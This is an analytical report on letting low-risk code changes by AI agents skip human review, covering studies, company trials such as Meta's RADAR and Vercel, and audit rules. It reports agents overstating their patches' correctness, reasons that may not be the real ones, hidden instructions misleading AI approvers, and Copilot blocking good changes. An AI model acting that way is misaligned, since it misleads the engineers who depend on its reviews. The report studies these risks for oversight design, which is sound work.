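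Developers say they struggle to review agents' code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of the 202 who answered the question, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents' code. About half (51%) found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible, and only 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of what agents wrote. The sample wasn't representative, and people who find review difficult may still catch many faults.

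### What people notice and AI misses

AI reviewers do worst on the files that tell agents how to behave. These files, such as AGENTS.md, are stored with the code and list things like which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. A mistake in one can affect everything an agent does afterwards, and ordinary tests can't check whether an instruction is sensible.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 changes to such files and found that 71.9% received no substantive review of the instructions. From the rest, they collected 1,962 reviewer concerns that they checked and found valid. They had three coding agents review most of these changes with access to the whole codebase. Codex raised 1.3% of the same concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode 3.9%. Together they raised 6.9%.

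People often pointed out omissions, incorrect statements about the project, or rules that shouldn't exist. In one case, a person noticed that a file referred to a folder that didn't exist, while OpenCode praised the file for its correct folder structure.

The study doesn't show that AI misses 96% of what matters. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are no longer the newest models, and they got no credit for valid concerns that people hadn't raised. The study also had no human comparison, and a second person might not have raised many of the first person's concerns either. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who reviewed the same program without AI help commented on quite different lines from one another.

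Research on ordinary code also finds that people and AI notice different things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT spotted only 10% of the quality issues that people had reported in 240 pull requests, but about 40% of its additional comments pointed to meaningful issues. In *PROBE* (2026), agents searched whole codebases for bugs and found at most 20.8% of those that maintainers fixed. Most of the agents' findings were real bugs, but these were more often local mistakes such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed incomplete input handling or faults in the parts of a program that other programs use.

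AI reviewers can also miss mistakes that only someone in the field would recognise. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested them on code with planted errors that broke the conventions of fields such as insurance and aviation maintenance. They caught between 0% and 100% of the errors, depending on how much the code hinted at the error. One function estimated interest rates by the wrong method, and an AI reviewer declared it correct in all five attempts. A programmer who knew nothing about finance would probably have missed it too.

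Even when AI finds a fault, the code's author may not fix it. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code edits that people suggested and 16.6% of those that AI suggested. AI made more than three times as many suggestions, so developers adopted about 14,500 from each source, but they left about 73,000 of the AI's suggestions unused, compared with about 11,000 from people. Some of the unused suggestions may have been right, which is another reason an AI reviewer's detection rate can overstate the protection it gives.

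### Does human review give any real assurance?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that companies should stop requiring human review for most changes. Agents can write hundreds of lines of convincing code containing subtle mistakes that are hard for a person to see by reading the edited lines. Reviewers approve the code because it looks right and the tests pass, so their approval provides "no genuine assurance". Monperrus adds that human review can't keep up with agents, and that agents can now serve every purpose of review at lower cost. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

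The survey and the growing queues at companies such as Meta support the point about capacity well, but the claim about assurance goes too far. Developers found half of the problems that Tufano and colleagues planted, and open-source reviewers had caught 102 bugs that Claude Opus 5 missed. A review can also be worth doing without guaranteeing that a change is sound. No experiment has measured how many faults people catch in agents' code, so "almost none" and "still half" are both guesses.

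Monperrus has better evidence for the argument that human review becomes less valuable as AI reviewers improve. The CRBugBench figures support it for ordinary features.

Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may silently approve a faulty change, and proposes requiring several independent agents to agree before a change goes in. However, the three agents that reviewed instruction files together still missed 93% of people's concerns. In CRBugBench, using several agents improved detection by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much, while telling one agent to explore more widely improved it by 5.8% and cost 10% more.

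Monperrus would keep human review for high-risk changes, so the disagreement with defenders of human review is largely about how risky a change must be before a person reviews it. The evidence supports raising that threshold for ordinary code that a capable AI has already reviewed. It gives much less support for dropping human review of changes to agents' instructions, or of changes that depend on knowledge of a particular field.

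### Sharing knowledge and agreeing on design

Catching errors is only one purpose of review. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a 2015 paper on Microsoft cited by Monperrus, argued that the main benefits there were shared knowledge and more maintainable code. Vercel similarly distinguishes verification (checking that a change works) from alignment (agreeing on what to build and how), and argues that most changes to a mature codebase need only verification.

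Zhong and colleagues found that in 31% of their comments on human-written code, human reviewers asked questions to understand the change, such as why the author had removed something. In another 4–6%, they shared knowledge about the project. Over 95% of AI reviewers' comments suggested improvements or reported defects.

Only 17% of people's comments on agents' code were questions of this kind. That could be a loss, because an agent's change has no human author who understands it, and the reviewer may be the only person who has ever read it.

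Monperrus suggests that agents could explain each change as it is merged, but concedes that teams would lose some of the informal conversation that helps people learn from one another. Pair programming and mentoring could replace part of it. Some Vercel teams kept reviewing for this reason, and 43% of low-risk changes still received a voluntary review after the policy changed. Of those reviews, 70% had no comments, so if anyone learned from them, it was mostly the reviewer.

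People can learn from a change just as well after it goes live, so reviewing a sample of auto-approved changes each week could spread knowledge and reveal problems the software missed, without delaying any changes.

Agreeing on a design is more useful before the agent starts. Monperrus proposes settling architecture in design documents and separate meetings. People seem willing to object at that stage, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Agents also make late objections easier to act on, because they will rewrite a finished change when asked. But if the team merges a poor design and builds ten more changes on top of it, the agent has to rewrite those too.

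## What happened where low-risk changes skipped human review?

Several companies now merge low-risk changes without human review, and those that have published results report very few failures. Nearly all the accounts come from the companies themselves. Ona and Anthropic sell the kind of tool they describe, and Vercel ran its trial on its own AI products. The companies also exempted their safest changes from review, so a low failure rate doesn't show that review had no benefit.

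### How Meta's RADAR handles a change

Meta has published the largest set of results. Adams and colleagues describe RADAR as a funnel. A change must pass every stage to merge without a reviewer, and a failure at any stage sends it to a person. For a change from Meta's coding agent, RACER, the stages are:

1. The agent must be following a runbook that Meta has admitted to the programme.
2. The runbook must have a clean record over the past 60 days and must not have used up its daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code.
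3. Fixed rules exclude some code altogether, such as open-source code and code that falls under US financial-reporting law.
4. The Diff Risk Score must place the change among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the runbook is on a list of those with strong safety records.
5. The AI reviewer must find no sign of risk in the edited code.
6. RADAR waits for a set period, in which a person can still reject the change, and then merges it.

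The default is stricter for changes that people write, and only the safest 5% qualify. The author must also have a suitable job and be linked to a team that handles urgent failures. If the change passes, the author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. Further checks determine whether that later review is skipped too.

Some scripts make one fully specified edit throughout the codebase, such as reorganising the lines that import other code. Engineers approve each script once, and its changes then need neither a risk score nor an AI review.

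Meta gives agents a looser threshold than its own engineers. One justification is that a runbook does one narrow job many times, so its record is a good guide to its next change, whereas an engineer's next change could be anything.

### What Meta's results leave open

When Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

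RADAR picks changes for being safe, so neither ratio measures the effect of skipping human review. In the older test data from Abreu and colleagues, the riskiest half of Meta's changes caused nearly eight times as many incidents as the safest half, when people normally reviewed both. RADAR narrows the selection further, to changes such as deleting unused code and adding tests. Suppose that, with human review, these changes would have caused incidents at one hundredth the rate of other changes. If skipping review doubled their risk, Meta would still have reported a rate one fiftieth that of other changes. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the changes were not assigned at random and that the comparison is not causal.

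Experts examined the incidents, and a footnote appears to mean that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is relevant evidence about what human review would have added, but it is hard to judge in hindsight what a reviewer might have noticed, and the experts were presumably judging their own employer's system.

The ratios also cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't merge. If all the reverts and incidents came from the changes it did merge, the rates for those changes would be about 1.6 times higher. Both would still be low, with the revert rate a little over half that of other changes and the incident rate about one thirty-first.

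During the rollout, Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this let more changes through without making the system less safe. They report that RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible changes, but they give no approval, revert or incident rate from before the threshold moved. The ratios of one third and one fiftieth cover the whole programme, so a rise in failures after the threshold moved might not show in them. To judge the new threshold, Meta would need the failure rate of the newly eligible changes, those between the 25th and 50th percentiles.

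The paper's main figure for speed is a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so Adams and colleagues probably mean that changes with human review took several times as long as those without it. Some of that gap would exist anyway, because the changes that people review are harder.

### Vercel's trial

Vercel's comparison was fairer because the reviewed and unreviewed changes had the same low-risk label. The company ran its trial in three phases on its largest codebase, which gets more than 400 changes a week. In the first phase, the classifier labelled every change without affecting anyone's work, while engineers spent about three weeks adjusting its instructions. In the second, it posted each label with its reasoning, and engineers could mark a label as incorrect. Software approved low-risk changes only in the third phase, and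 authors could still ask for a human review.

Vercel decided beforehand to stop the trial if reverts or rollbacks reached three times their usual rate, or if engineers turned against it. The usual revert rate was 1.7%, so the limit was a loose 5.1%. Even with 58% of all changes skipping review, as Vercel now reports, the revert rate among those changes would have to rise by nearly 6 percentage points to reach that limit.

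Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, and two of the 513 that a person reviewed anyway. It concluded that skipping review made no measurable difference, which is correct, but the trial was too small to detect anything except a large difference. If review had no effect, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group by chance about 19% of the time.

Each change's author also chose whether to have it reviewed. Authors may have requested review for the changes they were least sure of, which would make the reviewed group riskier from the start. Open-source maintainers seem to choose in a similar way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that in projects that merge some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests skipped review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes.

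Vercel's reviewers asked for alterations to 0.9% of low-risk changes, which is about 5 changes if Vercel counted only the reviewed ones and about 11 if it counted them all. If the unreviewed changes were similar, reviewers would have objected to at least six of them, yet Vercel reverted none. Perhaps the objections were minor, or authors sent the doubtful changes to reviewers. Some faults may also have gone live unnoticed. Vercel doesn't report what the objections were about, so there is no way to tell.

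The trial may have done the most good among the changes that people still reviewed. Each reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to just over 5, and the wait for a first review of a large, high-risk change fell from 24.7 hours to 9. Reviewers raised security concerns in 27.2% of reviews of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. If most of those concerns were valid, raising them could easily outweigh a few extra faults in styling and documentation. But the classifier had also begun to post a warning on each high-risk change, which might have prompted reviewers to mention security even without a lighter load.

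### Intercom, Ona, Rewind and Customer.io

Intercom approves more than 19% of its changes with no human reviewer. It began with a pilot of just over 100 changes and reverted none of them. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 changes went from writing to release with no human involvement, but Intercom doesn't give a revert rate for those.

The revert rates that other companies quote from Intercom compare changes by who wrote them, not by who reviewed them. In its server code, Intercom reverted 0.53% of the changes that AI wrote and 5.39% of those that people wrote. Agents were involved in over 93% of Intercom's changes, while software alone approved about 19%. People must therefore have approved roughly four fifths of the agents' changes, so a person had reviewed most of the code with the low revert rate. The few changes that people still write by hand may also be the difficult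 ones.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that the quality of agents' code changes also varied by vendor. It examined 37,623 changes by five commercial agents in public projects from December 2024 to July 2025. People reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human-written changes, but agents in general did not share that advantage.

Ona reports figures for speed but none for reverts or incidents. Stark compares the four weeks before Ona's AI began approving low-risk changes with the four weeks after, counting only changes that people wrote. The median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and the number of merged changes rose from 1,316 to 4,149. Not all of this is due to auto-approval, because Ona changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time. Its engineers also began writing smaller changes to meet the criteria, so the amount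 of work merged probably rose less than the number of changes. A person at Ona still merges each change.

Rewind had two weeks of data when North wrote. In the first week, its AI posted a verdict on every change but approved nothing. In the second, it approved changes in part of the company. About 40% of changes qualified, and North knew of no reverts or incidents among those the AI had approved. North calls the numbers "directional" and expects the share to fall, because many of the changes were one-line updates to the version number of an internal library that engineers had already tested.

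When a person also reviewed a change that Rewind's AI had approved, the two agreed about 99% of the time. Rewind had required 90% agreement before letting the AI approve anything. Agreement is a weak test of safety, since a reviewer who approved every change unread would always agree with the AI's approvals. Running the AI on old changes whose outcomes are known would be a better test. Rewind did run it on about 3,000 old changes before building the system, but mainly to predict the cost, how many changes would qualify, and how often the AI would disagree with reviewers.

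Customer.io, whose software sends messages to its clients' customers, has a longer record. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the company's AI approved more than 500 changes over three months with no incidents in the live system. The median time to merge those changes was 33 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours for all changes before the system existed. This comparison exaggerates the gain, because the 3.5-hour figure includes the hard changes that still take about a day. Bates doesn't report a revert rate, or a failure rate for a comparison group.

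Companies have little reason to publish a trial that went badly. The public learned from a leaked email that Amazon had required its junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that an internal briefing had linked a series of incidents to such changes. Amazon already had ordinary code review, so the incidents don't show what happens when review is skipped. But they do suggest that company blogs make AI-written code look better than internal records would.

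### How much does a clean record prove?

When n changes produce no failures, statisticians call the 3/n limit on the failure rate the "rule of three." The limit assumes that each change has the same small, independent chance p of failing. The probability that all n succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3.

For Vercel's 671 changes, the limit is about 0.45%. Vercel gives 0.6% because it used a slightly more cautious formula. The next table applies the rule to the companies that reported no failures. The last column assumes that a review costs $60 and catches half of the bad changes, and that the failure rate is as high as the data allow. Rewind didn't publish a count, so 80 is a generous estimate based on its roughly 40 changes a day.

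| Company | Changes without human review | Reported failures | True failure rate could be up to | Skipping review pays if a bad change costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 671 | No reverts | 0.45% | $27,000 |
| Customer.io | 500 | No incidents | 0.6% | $20,000 |
| Intercom (pilot) | 100 | No reverts | 3% | $4,000 |
| Rewind (live week) | About 80 | No reverts or incidents | 3.75% | $3,200 |

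A company deciding whether to leave certain changes unreviewed needs the failure rate of exactly those changes, so it doesn't matter here that the companies picked safe ones. That rate also limits how many failures review could prevent. The selection is a problem when someone uses the same figures to argue that AI reviews code better than people do, or that riskier changes could skip review too.

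Vercel's record is therefore good enough for changes to styling and documentation, where a mistake is unlikely to cost $27,000, but it would not be enough for changes to payments. If each bad change lost $500,000, a failure rate of 0.45% would mean an average loss of $2,250 per change, and a $60 review that caught half of the failures would prevent an average loss of $1,125. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 changes without a failure. At 400 changes a week, that would take Vercel 75 weeks, even if every change skipped review.

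Of these companies, only Meta has enough changes to measure rates that low, but it published ratios instead of counts. Its researchers have reported elsewhere that roughly two in a thousand changes cause outages. If that is about right for the changes RADAR didn't review, one fiftieth of that rate is 1 in 25,000, or around 21 incidents among the 535,290 changes. A $60 review that caught half of the bad changes would then save money only if the average incident cost more than $3 million. This rough calculation supports Meta's policy better than the comparison with other changes does.

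The rule of three also assumes that the risk stays the same, but it may change if the agent's model or instructions change. Ona treats a switch to another AI model as a significant change to its policy, which seems right. Strictly, the company should then start counting again. Few companies could do that each time a better model comes out, so they will often rely partly on evidence about a system they no longer use.

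A larger gap is that counts of reverts and incidents leave out faults nobody has noticed, and customers had little time to notice any in Rewind's two weeks. An engineer may also fix a small fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one.

### The same failure rate on more changes

Companies usually stop reviewing low-risk changes so that they can merge more of them. Even if each change is as safe as before, more merges mean more failures in total. Honeycomb, which makes tools for monitoring software, reports in *30 to 70 PRs a Day* that its merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 as AI came to write most of its new code, and that incidents grew roughly in proportion. Those figures cover all of Honeycomb's changes, not just the unreviewed ones.

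Anthropic's figures look better. *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) reports that the number of changes merged by the company's Claude Code team more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would still have risen by 20%. Whether that is a good result depends on how useful the extra changes were.

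The team also did more than skip human review. A low-risk change needs no human approval once it has passed automated review and security checks, a medium-risk change needs one person's approval, and a high-risk change needs two, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the team's own account. The team tries new features on Anthropic's employees first, then releases them to the public in stages. Any of these steps, or better models, could have lowered the share of reverts.

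Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) write in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the aim is to spend as little human time on review as possible without raising reverts or incidents. The team tracks the rates of both. It should also track the totals, because the number of changes is growing so fast that customers could see more failures even if the rates stay flat.

### Tests that would settle more

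A company could find out what human review adds by assigning it at random. Software would pick out the changes that qualify to skip review and send a random half of them to a reviewer anyway. The two groups would be equally risky on average, so a difference in failures too large to be chance would be due to the review. If an author asked for a review of a change in the unreviewed group, the company should still count the change in that group. Otherwise authors' choices would make the groups unequal, as they may have at Vercel.

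None of these companies reports having run such a test, and one reason may be how large it would have to be. Suppose 0.4% of low-risk changes fail without review and reviewers catch half of those. A company would need about 11,700 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The reviews would cost about $700,000 at $60 each, and the test would take more than a year at 400 changes a week. Meta would need over a million changes in each group for incidents as rare as those RADAR seems to cause.

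Randomising only the changes near the review threshold, where failures are more common, would be cheaper. If 2% of these fail without review and 1% fail with it, about 2,300 changes in each group would be enough to detect the difference, and the reviews would cost about $138,000. The answer also matters most for these changes, since nobody is proposing to review every corrected typo or to stop reviewing changes to passwords. A company that doesn't want to randomise could compare changes just above and below its cut-off. At Meta, a change at the 49th percentile of risk is nearly as risky as one at the 51st, but only the first can skip review.

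Random assignment still wouldn't reveal faults that nobody notices in either group. To find these, a company can take a random sample of its unreviewed changes some weeks after they merged and have experienced engineers look hard for faults. Mixing in some reviewed changes, without telling the engineers which are which, would stop them from being stricter with one kind. At ten minutes each, 300 unreviewed changes would take 50 hours. If the engineers found nothing serious, the rule of three would put the rate of serious faults below 1%, provided that they notice every fault. If they notice only half, the limit is 2%. The company can measure how many they notice by planting a few known faults in copies of the code they check.

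A company the size of Rewind could do the audit, but so far Rewind plans only to read a sample of its AI's comments each quarter. Someone also has to read the code, because the AI doesn't comment on faults it misses.

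## Which decisions do auditors and laws reserve for a person?

None of the main standards and laws in the table requires a person to read every code change, though some restrict who may approve or release one. An auditor may still expect a person to approve a change, even if the company has worked out that the review isn't worth $60.

| Rule | Must a person review every code change? | Must a second person take part? |
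|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, an audit of a service company's controls | No, but the company needs a controlled process | Guidance advises that nobody approve their own work |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, a US law on listed companies' financial reporting | No, but the company needs effective controls | Depends on the controls the company chooses |
| PCI DSS, for companies that handle payment cards | No, software may do the review | Yes, if people do the review |
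| ISO 27001 (information security) and ISO 42001 (AI management), as Rewind reads them | No, but Rewind requires it for sensitive code | Rewind cites no such rule |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | No, it covers oversight of high-risk AI systems in use | No |

### A controlled process can include software

In a SOC 2 audit, an independent accountant examines a service company's controls and writes a report that the company can show its clients. Criterion CC8.1 covers changes to software. The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, publishes the criteria with "points of focus" for each, which are considerations rather than criteria, according to the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023). Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes* reproduces one that calls for "a process" to approve changes before implementation but does not specify that a person must approve them.

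Vercel designed its policy with its head of governance, risk and compliance, and argues that compliance frameworks require a well-defined process, not review by a colleague. It also says its records have improved because every change now comes with the classifier's reasons. An auditor can use those reasons to see why a change skipped review, but not to confirm that the code was sound.

Auditors may still expect more than the criterion requires. The security company UnderDefense, advertising a webinar with an accounting firm, warns that SOC 2 auditors often expect to see people reviewing code and approving changes. UnderDefense has a commercial interest in this warning, but companies do seem unsure. In the forum post *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, somebody considering AI-only review asks how others define "approval" when they describe their controls. The definition matters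 because an auditor checks whether a company follows the controls it has described. If the description still says that a second engineer approves each change, every auto-approved change violates that control, even if the change is safe.

G5 Cybersecurity reproduces another point of focus, a process for authorising changes before anyone develops them. This requirement is harder to apply when software identifies the changes to make, as when a program at Meta detects unused code and creates a task to delete it. However, Meta decides in advance which runbooks may skip review, which could count as authorising a category of changes.

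Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, listed companies must assess their controls over financial reporting. Their auditors follow *AS 2201* (2007), a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors. The standard doesn't require code review, but program changes matter a great deal to the audit. For example, an auditor who has tested a bank's interest calculation once may rely on it the next year without repeating the test if the bank controls program changes effectively and the calculation hasn't changed. If an agent tidies that code every month, the auditor may have to test it again each year, even if the interest comes out the same.

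Under the PCAOB standard, auditors must test a control directly and may not conclude that it works just because they found no misstatements in the accounts. By the same logic, Vercel's 671 changes without a revert wouldn't prove that its classifier is an effective control. An auditor would want to check a sample of changes to see whether the classifier's rule was applied correctly.

Auditors don't have to test controls whose failure could not plausibly cause a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to investors, so an audit would normally leave out edits to a marketing page. Meta goes further than the audit standard requires by excluding all code covered by the financial-reporting law from auto-approval. This probably saves effort, because Meta doesn't have to show its auditor that RADAR is a reliable control over the accounts.

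Rewind has published its own interpretation of the two ISO standards. Its compliance lead joined the project at the start and helped produce a controls mapping. According to North, the mapping lists, for each control, the part of Rewind's system that satisfies it and the evidence an auditor can request. For ISO 27001, Rewind relies on its ban on auto-approving security-sensitive changes and on a searchable record of every AI approval. For ISO 42001, it relies on continuous monitoring, a formal quarterly review, and a command that lets any engineer send a change to a person. Nothing in this interpretation suggests that either standard requires human review of every change, though an auditor could disagree with it.

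### Payment software needs somebody accountable for its release

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, requires companies to review certain software for security flaws before release. The requirement covers software that companies write, or have written for them, for systems that handle card data or connect to those that do. The review may be manual, automated or both.

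If people do the review, the reviewer must know about secure coding and must not be the author, and management must approve the change. "Management" can be anyone who is formally accountable for releases and neither wrote nor reviewed the code. A manually reviewed change therefore involves three people, or two if an agent wrote it.

This requirement applies only to manual review, so a company that replaces its human reviewers with an AI reviewer no longer has to meet it. The company must still authorise each change. It must also separate the roles of people who work on test systems from those of people who run the live system, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live.

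The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, which is non-binding guidance, advises against letting AI give management-level approvals, because an AI system can't accept responsibility. It also advises against fully automating the route from writing code to deploying it.

A person can still approve some actions in bulk. In the council's example, AI helps choose and install software patches, and a responsible person gives either blanket approval or separate approval for each system, depending on the risk. If auditors accept the same approach for code changes, a named manager could approve a category such as documentation fixes once instead of approving every fix.

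### The EU AI Act covers the product more than the coding agent

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while the systems are in use. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the areas of use that can make a system high-risk under Annex III, including recruitment, credit checks, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. AI in products such as medical devices and lifts can also be high-risk, under Annex I.

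Writing software is not on the list. A program that ranks job applicants may be high-risk, but a coding agent doesn't become high-risk by helping to build it. If the program is high-risk, Article 14 requires its maker to ensure that a recruiter can oversee the rankings, but it doesn't require anyone to review the agent's code.

Annex III covers workforce management, so a company that uses AI to rate engineers from their review records should check whether that system is high-risk. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) points out that not every AI system in a listed area is high-risk.

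None of these high-risk obligations applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in Annex I products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Companies must already support AI literacy among staff who use AI systems on their behalf, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). This would include engineers who work with coding agents.

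A high-risk system that is on the market before the date the Act sets for it comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An agent's change could therefore bring an older product under the law even if the code works correctly. A company with such a product has good reason to send major design changes to a lawyer as well as an engineer.

### Approval that rises with the possible harm

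A single level of approval is rarely enough where software failures can injure people. NASA's software handbook provides for several levels of control, depending on a change's effect. A change to software that several projects share may need approval from more than one authority, and released code may need stricter control than it did during development. NASA's examples of who might authorise a change are project leads, safety officers and change control boards (committees that decide on changes).

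Suppose an engineer corrects the code that reads a temperature sensor. While one project is still developing the code, the project's lead might be able to approve the correction alone. If three spacecraft in flight use the code, all three projects and a safety officer might have to agree, because L, the loss if the correction is wrong, is far larger.

The review threshold determines only whether a person reviews the change. NASA's approach also varies who must approve it and how many approvals it needs. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Code team requires a second human approval for high-risk changes.

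Someone who isn't a programmer can authorise a change. An older guide from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, quotes a draft federal audit manual under which an application's users generally have the main responsibility for authorising changes to it. For a hospital's prescribing software, those users would be clinicians and pharmacists.

### Nobody should both write and release a change

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can write a change and release it alone. It guards against fraud as well as mistakes. A payroll programmer who wanted to divert a cent from every salary would need a colleague to help or to overlook the change. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* describes the principle in SOC 2's points of focus as ensuring that nobody can approve or test their own work.

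The principle is harder to apply when one AI model writes a change and another approves it. A second employee adds protection because they judge the change separately and could lose their job for helping to hide a fraud. A model has no job to lose, and two copies of the same model are likely to miss some of the same faults. A hidden instruction that misleads one copy may also mislead the other.

Models from different companies may be less likely to miss the same problems, but Rewind found it hard to make a second model's review mandatory. It tried requiring a review from GitHub's Copilot alongside its own AI reviewers. Copilot blocked good changes by reporting that it couldn't review them, so Rewind made Copilot's reviews advisory.

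Using two very different models doesn't separate duties if one engineer controls both. An engineer who can edit the approving agent's instructions can write a harmful change and have the agent approve it. The company therefore has to protect those instructions as carefully as the code. At Rewind, a person must review any edit to the approval policy or to the AI reviewers' instructions, and the AI can't edit either.

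The PCI Security Standards Council also recommends giving each AI system its own limited credentials and treating it as a potential "malicious insider" when planning for attacks. A company can use separate credentials to stop the agent that writes a change from approving it under another name.

### Does clicking "merge" count as a second check?

Rewind lets its AI approve an agent's change, but only a person can merge it, and that person becomes accountable for it. Ona requires a person to merge every change, whoever wrote it. Stark describes this merge as the approval that SOC 2 auditors can trace.

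Both rules put a person's name on the record, but neither ensures that a second person takes part. Stark credits some of Ona's speed to engineers merging their changes immediately, while the work is fresh in their minds. If the merge counts as the approval, these engineers are approving their own work, and if the AI's review counts instead, the separation of duties depends on the AI.

Rewind's rule, as North describes it, has a similar gap, because an engineer could tell an agent to write a change and then merge it. GitHub partly addresses this by barring the developer who requested the Copilot agent's work from approving it.

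A person who clicks "merge" without reading the code catches almost no mistakes. The click does make that person accountable for the change, which may be enough for a documentation fix. For code that moves money or controls who can log in, a company that wants protection from fraud needs the code to be read by someone who neither wrote it nor asked an agent to write it. This adds back some of the delay that auto-approval removed, but only for a small share of changes.

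Before letting its AI approve anything, Rewind also wrote a risk assessment, which North describes as a requirement of ISO 42001. The assessment lists 13 ways the system could fail, such as approving a malicious change, losing its credentials to an attacker, or judging changes less well after a model upgrade. Rewind rated the likelihood and worst credible impact of each, and concluded that all 13 risks were low or minimal with its safeguards in place. It accepted the few high-impact risks in writing, because each could happen only if several independent safeguards failed at once.

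The safeguards may not be as independent as this assumes. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 times, independently, all three fail together once in a million times. If two of them always fail together, all three fail together once in 10,000 times. Rewind packages its specialist AI reviewers as a single Claude Code plugin, so a weakness in the underlying model could affect many of them at once. Its list of protected files is a more independent safeguard, because ordinary code enforces it regardless of what the AI reviewers conclude.

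## Who should apply the rule to each change?

A rule that a person must review changes to login code has no effect until a person or program decides that a change touches login code. Rewind uses ordinary code to make that decision, based on a list of protected files. Elsewhere, the decision is made by the change's author, the agent that wrote it, a second AI model or the code owner. They have different information about the change, and some benefit from calling it safe.

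| Who decides | What they know | What they gain by wrongly calling a change safe | Time needed | What others can check later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author | The purpose of the change, and any private doubts | A shorter wait | Seconds | Only a label, unless the author must give reasons |
| The agent that wrote it | The task, the code and its own test results | A finished task, which its training rewarded | Seconds | Its stated reasons, which may not be the real ones |
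| A second AI model | The edited lines and whatever else it can open | Nothing directly | Minutes | Its stated reasons, though a second run may differ |
| Fixed code | File names, sizes and other tools' findings | Nothing | Under a second | The whole decision, by running it again |
| The code owner | The system, its users and its past failures | Less reviewing to do | Often hours | A name and a time, and any written reasons |

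### The author

*Code Reviews*, a short policy from the software company Camunda, requires a second person to review every change except low-risk ones that an AI has already reviewed. Five kinds of change count as low-risk: simple fixes to release processes and to the jobs that build and test the code, configuration changes, documentation updates, small adjustments to internal tools, and corrections of errors and typos. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether a change is low-risk. In practice, the change's author probably decides, since they would otherwise have to ask a colleague for a review.

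The list leaves room for judgement. Suppose an engineer halves the database timeout of a live service. This is a configuration change, which is exempt, but it also affects production, which under the policy is a reason for a second person to review it. An author in a hurry will be tempted to call it a configuration change and skip the review.

Ona forbids engineers to classify their own changes because of that temptation, which can be strong. Stark reports that 13% of changes got their first approval within ten minutes before Ona's AI began approving changes, and 73% did afterwards. Ona also records the AI's reasons on each criterion and the name of the engineer who merged the change. Camunda's policy doesn't require any record of why a change counted as low-risk.

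The two companies also disagree about what is safe. Ona has a person review every change to its build-and-test settings, whereas Camunda exempts simple fixes to them. Ona's caution is easier to defend, because an edit to these settings can switch off tests that every later change relies on.

Camunda's approach costs almost nothing to run, and authors know things that a classifier can't detect, such as whether they understood the function they edited. An older guideline from the code-hosting service GitLab, *Getting your merge request reviewed, approved, and merged*, relies on that knowledge more cautiously. It lets an author with a trivial change skip the first reviewer and go directly to a maintainer, who must still approve it. If the author misjudges the change, it misses one human check rather than all of them.

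Authors are also more believable when they ask for a review than when they decline one, because asking takes up their time. A company can therefore act on an author's request for review without accepting an author's judgment that a change doesn't need one.

### The agent that wrote the change

An agent has just read the code, so it can immediately give an opinion on whether the change needs human review. That opinion is useful only if the agent can tell when it is wrong, and measurements from 2026 suggest that agents usually can't.

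Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. They then asked a separate agent, built on the same model that wrote the patch, how likely each finished patch was to be correct. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the average estimate was 73% and the true success rate was 35%. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

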